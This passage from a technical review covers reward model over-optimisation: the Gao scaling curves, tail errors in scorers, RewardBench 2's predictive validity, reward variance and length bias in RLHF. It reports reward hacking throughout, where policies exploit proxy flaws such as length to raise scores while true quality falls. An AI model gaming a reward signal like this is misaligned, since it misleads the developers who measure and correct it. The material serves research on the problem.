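KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, *d*, as their measure of distance. Best-of-16 has *d* = 1.35. They fitted the gold reward, *R*, with two curves:

Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b*·ln *d*)

In both curves, *b* sets how quickly the benefit of further optimisation declines. Both *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the method. The second curve can't be accurate very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

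The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and its height is *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b*·ln *d* − *b*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and its height is *b*·exp(*a*/*b* − 1). The gold reward falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

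The table shows best-of-n with illustrative values, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, and a proxy reward that rises by 1.2 for each unit of distance *d*. This linear rise is a simplification, since Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward was only roughly linear in *d* and harder to predict than the gold reward.

| Draws (*n*) | KL in nats | Distance (*d*) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
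| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Going from 147 draws to 60,000 raises the proxy reward by more than half but lowers the gold reward by a third. A developer who saw only the proxy column would keep increasing the number of draws. Stopping far too early loses much less, since 16 draws achieve 90% of the best possible gold reward.

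The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000. The curve still fit, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to data they already had.

The curves fitted for reinforcement learning could use the same *a* for every proxy size, with only *b* falling as the proxies grew. The peak is very sensitive to *b*. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from *d* = 4.5 to *d* = 10.3. The same one-quarter cut in *b* moves the best-of-n peak out by only a third. A modest underestimate of *b* could therefore lead a developer to stop reinforcement learning far too late.

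A developer cannot assume that a distance from the starting policy that is safe for one method is also safe for the other. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its start than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, the two methods looked fairly similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

With the usual penalty for drift from the starting model, the proxy reward was higher at a given distance from that model, but the gold reward wasn't measurably better. The penalty's effect on the gold reward was therefore like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

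Collecting fresh labels on the policy's new answers and retraining the proxy looks more promising. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages with a new proxy for each, the reinforcement learning curve implies an extra gold reward of *b*·*d*·ln *k*. This gain was calculated, not measured, and the calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The formula must fail for large *k*, since the gain can't grow forever.

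### Why selection finds the answers a scorer overrates

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and that the true reward and the error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such a scorer ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If we pick the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 16, its proxy reward will average 2.5, but half of that is error, so its true reward will average 1.25. This gap appears without any change to the scorer or the policy, because the answer with the highest proxy reward is usually both better than average and overrated.

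This kind of error makes the proxy reward too optimistic, but it can't produce over-optimisation. In the example, the true reward always averages half the proxy reward, so the two rise together. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to optimisation moving the policy away from the answers the proxy was trained on, so that features that used to indicate quality stop doing so. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

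The scores of correct and incorrect answers can also differ in spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, point out that best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest among the wrong ones. With bell-shaped scores, the averages matter most when *n* is small and the spreads when *n* is large. So if correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises and then falls. They estimate the turnover as

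*n*\* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The scorer ranks the correct answer higher in 72% of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, and best-of-2 raises accuracy from 50% to 61%. The formula puts the turnover at 23 draws, but this is only a rough guide because it relies on an approximation for very large *n*. In this example, the highest wrong score actually catches up with the highest correct score, on average, at about 200 draws, when accuracy is back to about 50%. With more draws, accuracy falls below that, and the developer would do better to take the first answer without using the scorer.

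An imperfect scorer doesn't have to cause a rise and then a fall. Yano and colleagues' theory also allows accuracy to improve throughout, worsen throughout, or worsen before it improves. Wahi gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward.

### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Two scorers with the same overall accuracy can do very different amounts of damage, depending on where in the ranking their errors fall. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a policy trained to the optimum under a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting policy. The paper measures an answer's true quality by its percentile among the starting policy's answers. The trained policy gives an answer at proxy percentile *u* a weight proportional to e^(*u*/β). At β = 0.15, the top tenth of answers by proxy score supply about half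 of the policy's output, and the bottom half supply 3%.

Zhang and colleagues' formula can be used to compare two scorers. Both are perfect except that one reverses the order of the worst 40% of answers and the other reverses the best 40%. Both answers in a random pair fall in the reversed part 16% of the time, so each scorer has a pairwise accuracy of 84%. The trained policy also drifts equally far from the starting policy with either scorer. The table gives the average true percentile of the trained policy's answers; the average was 50% before training.

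| β | KL in nats | Order of worst 40% reversed | Order of best 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.15 | 0.91 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 62% |

A scorer's errors among the best answers cause over-optimisation, in which true quality peaks at about 70% and then falls, but errors among bad answers hardly matter because a well-optimised policy no longer produces such answers. A developer who knew only the 84% figure could not tell which scorer they had.

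*Chasing the Tail* used rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. The original rubrics agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 66% of pairs from a weak model but on only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. The 40% is low partly because the team counted ties as errors, and probably also because good answers are harder to tell apart, but it still means the rubrics often could not separate the answers that mattered most.

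GPT-4.1 then revised the rubrics by comparing pairs of very good answers and adding criteria to distinguish them. Agreement on the stronger pairs rose to between 48% and 49%. In long training runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse, while those trained with rubrics refined on several varied pairs maintained their performance for much longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which would normally make the results suspect, but scores on separate benchmarks with criteria from experts followed the same pattern.

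Rubrics can fail even when their criteria look sensible. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions and tested on a harder set from outside its training data. Its gold score on that set peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had climbed to 72% and the gold score had fallen. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Evidence from people and from checkable answers

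The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments stands in for human judgement, and it can be wrong. In one example, they asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to select the best answer from a sample. With 10 samples, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, which is typical over-optimisation. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The team notes that single questions don't follow the average curve closely, but this ranking is an error in the gold model itself.

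The gold model may share errors with the proxies, which have the same architecture and learned from its labels. If it does, the gold reward could keep rising past the point where people would start to like the answers less. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the lack of any measure of the gap between the labels and what people want. Their gold labels were also perfectly consistent, which human labels never are. Their fitted numbers may therefore not apply to human preferences, even if the shape of the curves is right.

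Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to judge summaries from policies optimised to different degrees against an early version of their reward model. As optimisation increased, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' choices, meaning that labellers tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

The evidence that true reward rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence that the curve has a logarithmic term. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. The curve *d*(*a* − *b*·ln *d*) fitted well there too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in *d*, the shape that Gao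 and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well.

Mathematics problems don't need a judge because anyone can check the final answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used a publicly available reward model to select among sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. As the number of samples per problem increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. This is probably the cleanest confirmation of the pattern, because accuracy was measured against known correct answers rather than by another learned model.

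Their theory explains why a scorer with a small average error can still lead to poor selection. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let *C* measure how concentrated the target policy is on answers that the starting policy rarely writes. A policy that writes only the best sixteenth of answers has *C* = 16. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which its true reward falls short of the target policy's by at least ¼√(*C*·ε²). With ε = 0.1, this minimum shortfall is 0.1 when the target is the best sixteenth of answers and 0.5 when it is the best four-hundredth. These are worst cases, but a small average error on the starting policy's answers doesn't rule them out. The same paper proposes a more cautious selection rule that relies less on the highest scores, and its accuracy did not decline with more draws.

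Extra draws sometimes stop helping without doing harm. In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025), accuracy on reasoning problems levelled off at about 30 draws, although the chance that at least one answer was correct kept rising. The policy increasingly produced correct answers that the reward model did not select.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a model on yes/no legal questions and found that its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The reward was a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave no credit for correct answers, so the result is weaker evidence about learned scorers than the size of the drop suggests.

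The model also didn't become much worse at law. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, which accounts for the entire drop in accuracy. The instructions required the answer on the last line and responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward formula kept rewarding length past that limit. Responses grew to fill the limit, so the answer line was probably often cut off. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, though this rests on about 35 answers from a single training run. The study shows what a badly designed reward can do, but not how far a developer can safely optimise a learned one.

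*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training a policy on degraded versions of an exact checker while scoring every output with the exact checker. With one degraded version, the proxy reward ended at 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Output length stayed unremarkable, so the common precaution of watching for unusually long answers would have missed the problem.

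### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln *M*, *K*))

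When *K* is the smaller of the two, the gain grows with *d* = √*K*, which agrees with the early, rising part of the older curves. The limit set by the data is new. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data provide no evidence that any other answer is better than average. Optimisation therefore amounts to picking the best of a limited number of known answers, and the expected best of *m* draws from a bell curve grows only as √(ln *m*).

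To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any *n*. With the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. ln *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(ln *M*) fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

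This implies steeply diminishing returns from preference data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln *M*) from 2.5 to 3.6, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it only to 4.3. According to the theory, the permitted divergence should grow with ln *M*, so ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats of divergence, or ten times as many draws in best-of-n. A developer can't use this rule to find the initial limit, because the limit also depends on how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about others, which the theory takes as given.

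The new experiments share some limitations with the earlier ones. The labels again come from a reward model, and the team selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. The theory assumes that gold rewards follow a bell-shaped distribution, but the distributions were skewed on the four prompts the team examined. In practice, a developer also could not locate the peaks without access to the true reward.

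The theory does not by itself explain why the true reward eventually falls. In the construction that achieves the stated growth rate, the proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so allowing more optimisation can never lower the expected true reward. Real reward models lack this property. They can give very high scores to answers about which their training data provide almost no information, where a best estimate would stay close to the average.

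## RewardBench and whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Developers choosing between reward models rarely have a gold model or an answer key to test them against, and training a separate policy with each candidate takes a lot of compute. Most use a benchmark instead. This works only if the reward models that score highest on the benchmark also tend to produce the best policies, a property called predictive validity.

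### From two answers per prompt to four

RewardBench appeared in 2024. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues call it the first and most widely used benchmark for reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025). Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a bad one, and the score is pairwise accuracy. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and their prompts come from tests developers already use to evaluate language models.

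That choice of prompts makes it hard to tell how well RewardBench scores predict training results. A reward model may score well on RewardBench and improve results on those tests because the same questions appear in both. Malik and colleagues also suspect that developers had begun to tune their reward models to RewardBench, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other people's reward models than for the team's own.

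About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that real users had put to a chatbot. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one acceptable answer and three unacceptable ones, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%:

- **Factuality:** Three answers contain errors, often deep in the text. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- **Precise instruction following:** Only one answer obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". All four come from the same language model, so that general quality doesn't give the right one away.
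- **Mathematics:** Only one answer is correct. The team checked every item by hand.
- **Safety:** One answer properly declines a request and three comply with it.
- **Focus:** Three answers miss the point of the prompt, for example by responding to a slightly different question.
- **Ties:** Several answers are equally right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow".

The ties domain also tests the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 3 and "brown" 2. Both correct answers, "red" and "green", score higher than "brown", but the reward model loses marks because the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". In training, it would push a policy harder towards "red" than away from "brown".

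Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The 14 ordinary reward models that the RewardBench 2 team trained scored from 76% to 89% on the old benchmark and from 50% to 73% on the new one. Some of this drop comes from having to pick the right answer out of four instead of two. A reward model that scores the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent.

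The table shows some of the highest scores, in percent, that Malik and colleagues report. The standings are from 2025, and newer versions have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which served as LLM judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
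| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 72.9 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 76.5 |

The leading model, which has only 8 billion parameters, scores 18 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on focus but 12 points lower on mathematics, so the average is a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular use. The nearly perfect focus scores may also partly reflect how the team made the bad answers. In the factuality domain, reward models detected errors more easily when the team had told a language model to make them than when models had made them unprompted, so the surface form of the deliberately spoiled answers may reveal that they are bad.

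### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning disagree

To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n results, Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. They scored the answers with each of 113 reward models and measured how well each model's highest-scoring answers did on the tests. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

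The team deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which one was picked, and results on the different tests stopped correlating even with each other. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to picking from answers of mixed quality, and a developer with a strong model should probably expect a lower one.

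They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with preference data that matched the training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
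| Built on a Tulu model, with preference data from other prompts only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, barely improved the policy, while the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. The three reward models built on Llama were also the best of the 17 at best-of-n selection. A developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score, or even by a best-of-n trial, would have picked one of the worst for reinforcement learning.

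Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same family as the policy. The mismatch here was fairly small, because Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. The team also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family, but did not show that this causes the poor results.

Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the trained policies' average scores. Excluding the three reward models with flipped labels changes that correlation to −0.72 and lowers the best-of-n correlation from 0.91 to 0.65. The negative correlation isn't a general result, since it depends on the team's decision to include five mismatched reward models. But it shows that a few very poor scorers can make a benchmark look predictive when it can't rank the scorers a developer would consider.

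### Benchmarks designed to predict training results

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and put the trained models on a large crowdsourcing platform where people vote between answers. They considered 12 metrics in 12 domains to find which measurements of a reward model best predicted those votes. The resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has one part based on human preferences and another based on questions with checkable answers.

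This criterion is better than most because the votes are on text the trained models wrote, which is the policy-induced distribution. RewardBench 2 was not validated against such votes. A benchmark that predicts results in its designers' training setup may not predict them in someone else's, and we can test this with the 17 reward models from the previous experiment. The table gives each benchmark's correlation with the policies' averages after PPO.

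| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preferences | 0.89 | −0.29 |

The human-preference part performs best, but it also fails to identify the better reward models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this part because the outcome here is performance on standard tests, whereas Frick and colleagues set out to predict human votes.

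A scorer that agrees with general preferences may also miss what a particular person wants. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers in which one meets a user's personal criteria and the other deliberately avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers and was also the most accurate judge, though its accuracy did not exceed 75.9% in any of the three domains. These results do not show how much it benefited from judging its own text.

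The judges did much better than chance, which is surprising because they normally saw nothing about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what people generally like. But the rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human raters scored them 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. That difference is small next to the gap of more than 3 points on the personal criteria, but a judge could use it without knowing anything about the user.

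Ma and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that their benchmark correlates strongly with training results. Across only six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy figure comes from roughly a thousand pairs. That makes each model's accuracy precise, but the correlation still rests on six models. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had even lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

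### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, based on how widely a reward model's scores are spread. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the average for the policy's answers to the same prompt. If the answers the policy is likely to write all score nearly the same, training barely changes the policy, even if the scores rank the answers perfectly.

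Reward variance is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers and the mean score. When it is low, small changes to the policy hardly change the expected reward, so training is slow.

Suppose a policy writes four answers, W, X, Y and Z, equally often, and their true rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A wide scorer gives them those values, while a narrow scorer gives them 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0.5 and rank every pair correctly, but the variance is 0.05 for the wide scorer and 0.0005 for the narrow one. Each answer's score is ten times as far from the mean under the wide scorer (for Z, 0.3 rather than 0.03). With small steps and no drift penalty, the policy therefore follows the same path under both scorers but needs ten times as many steps under the narrow one.

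More steps don't help once there is a drift penalty. The table shows the best possible policy at β = 0.1 and adds a third scorer that has the wide spread but swaps the scores of X and Y.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | How often the policy writes Z | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 100% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Narrow | 100% | 33% | 0.55 |
| Wide, with X and Y swapped | 83% | 86% | 0.75 |

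The scorer with a ranking error trains a much better policy than the narrow scorer with none, but the narrow scorer would score higher on a benchmark that counts correct rankings.

In this example, the developer could fix this by multiplying the narrow scorer's output by ten. Real reward models are harder to fix because the spread of their scores differs between prompts, so a factor that suits one prompt will be too large for another. Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, but this also magnifies differences that are only noise.

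Variance also depends on the policy. If a scorer separates terrible answers from mediocre ones but gives all good answers about the same score, its scores will vary widely for a weak policy and almost not at all for a strong policy that rarely writes anything terrible. The same reward model can therefore suit one developer but not another, so no single benchmark score can be right for both.

### Errors that do no harm

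Pairwise accuracy also weights every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors make no difference to training and others speed it up.

In their simplest model, training changes each answer's log weight in the policy at a rate equal to

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and the policy writes it 1% of the time. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and appears 20% of the time, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's log weight grows at 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016. The mediocre answer's grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, about 17 times as fast. Soon the policy almost always writes the mediocre answer. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer has become very rare, and training almost stops.

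If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer scores above it, so the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that training with the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training with this error if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They also identify two kinds of harmless error. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, since an answer with such a score generally won't gain probability. The other is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never produces, though the guarantee for these rare answers weakens exponentially as training gets longer. The proofs concern a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so they show that these effects can happen but don't establish how common they are.

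Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. If that average is 0.5, a reward model that gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3 makes an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the new measure. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.7, both measures count an error. The new measure may exclude too many errors, because the answer that scored 0.2 could be excellent, in which case the reward model is training the policy to avoid it.

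To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently improve the predictions. Even with these changes, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The main experiments again used another reward model as the true reward, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

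The same theory applies to partial credit, where a more informative reward isn't always better. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

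### Accuracy in different domains

An overall benchmark score can be misleading even as a measure of agreement with people. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to help rank 18 language models, after checking two of the reward models against human votes. One is a private model from LM Arena, a site where people vote between answers from different language models. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.4% on RewardBench 2. The table shows how often each gave the higher score to the answer that won the human vote, excluding ties.

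| Domain | Pairs | Private reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The public model's 57% on coding comes from 195 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the model may be hardly better than chance. RewardBench 2 has no coding domain, so its scores could not have shown a weakness in coding specifically. It also tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer, while LM Arena voters could prefer an answer for any reason. A reward model can therefore do well by one criterion and badly by the other even if neither test is wrong.

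The private model had an advantage because LM Arena trained it on over five million human preferences, presumably including many votes of the same kind. Li and colleagues also don't report how often two voters would agree on these pairs, so the highest accuracy a scorer could reach is unknown. But the private model's results show that a scorer can do much better than 57% on coding.

These errors matter when developers use the scores to compare systems. When the 18 language models were ranked only by the private reward model's scores, the rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with LM Arena's public rankings in the three specialist domains. With the public reward model, the correlations were 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.25 for other expert knowledge. Li and colleagues' method combines the scores with results on questions with known answers, so its rankings depend much less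 on the choice of reward model.

Another way to learn more than a single accuracy figure shows is to examine a reward model's internal representations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on these representations to predict six attributes of an answer, such as correctness and verbosity. For one reward model, UltraRM-13B, the classifiers predicted yes/no labels correctly 74.5% of the time for helpfulness but only 54.5% of the time for harmlessness. Huo and colleagues report that results on their benchmark correlate strongly with PPO results. However, the classifiers only show what information the reward model contains, and some of that information may not affect its score.

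### Ranking tests as a screen

Benchmarks like RewardBench 2 are useful because they are quick to run and can identify the worst reward models. Testing a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes, far less than a training run. The reward model that scored 6.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, lowered its policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0 in PPO training, and its benchmark score alone would have been reason enough to reject it. Malik and colleagues describe accuracy as a prerequisite for good training but not a guarantee of it.

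This defence is correct within its limits, but it holds the benchmark to a low standard. Among the nine reward models that matched the policy, one that scored 49.8 trained a policy as good as those trained with reward models that scored 68. A difference of a few points between top-scoring reward models is therefore a weak reason to prefer one for reinforcement learning, although it may be a fair reason for best-of-n. The evidence that the screen works also comes from reward models that the team had sabotaged. Reward models with the problems a developer is likely to meet in practice, such as being from the wrong family, passed it easily.

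Malik and colleagues advise developers using PPO to apply the top-ranked reward model's training method and data to a model from the same family as the policy, rather than download the top-ranked model itself.

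## Length bias in reward models and chat leaderboards

Language models usually write longer answers after training with human feedback. Researchers noticed this early but mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the PPO algorithm. The added length is a problem only if the answers improve less than their scores suggest. Many scorers have a length bias, meaning that they give longer answers higher scores than the content justifies. A model in training can exploit this bias more easily than most flaws in a scorer because it can lengthen any answer.

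### Reward gains from longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward that policies gained in PPO training came from length, using three settings. WebGPT has long answers to open questions, labelled with human preferences. Stack has answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes. RLCD has assistant dialogues in which a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one of them after being told to answer badly.

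"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Suppose short answers score 1 and long answers score 2, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, but the gain within each bin is zero because all of the improvement comes from length.

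On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain remained when answers of equal length were compared. That figure is uncertain because answers grew so much that few length bins contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept answers shorter, the share was still only 15%. On RLCD, it was 27% with the usual penalty and 19% with the stronger one. The shares were higher on Stack, at 53% and 57%, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

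The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so a 117-token answer scores 0.75 regardless of its content. Prompted language models compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

| Setting | Average length before and after PPO | Reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
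|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

According to these judges, the learned reward models did no better than a formula that ignores the content. The judges may prefer long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

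Training on length therefore seems to have improved the answers in some way besides making them longer. The team guesses that the drift penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the policy must reach the target by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. Either way, a developer can't take a higher win rate as evidence that the reward model measured helpfulness.

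### From a small imbalance to a strong preference

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet when reward models trained on these labels scored eight answers to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on average. The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted 61.5% of held-out labels, only about six points more than always picking the longer answer would have.

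To see how this happened, Singhal and colleagues tracked the scores that the reward models gave the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs, the scores stayed close together, so the models had learned little about which answer was better. In most of the pairs they ranked confidently and correctly, the preferred answer was the longer one. When they were confident and wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer. The models learned length more easily than whatever else had influenced the labels. Cruz and colleagues found a similar result for policies, which tended to rely on whichever cue was easiest to detect.

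Paid annotators can't be the only source of length bias, since Stack's labels are upvotes and RLCD's are synthetic. Rubrics can produce it too. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Longer answers to a prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but they did no better on criteria that reward leaving something out.

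### When a preference for length is an error

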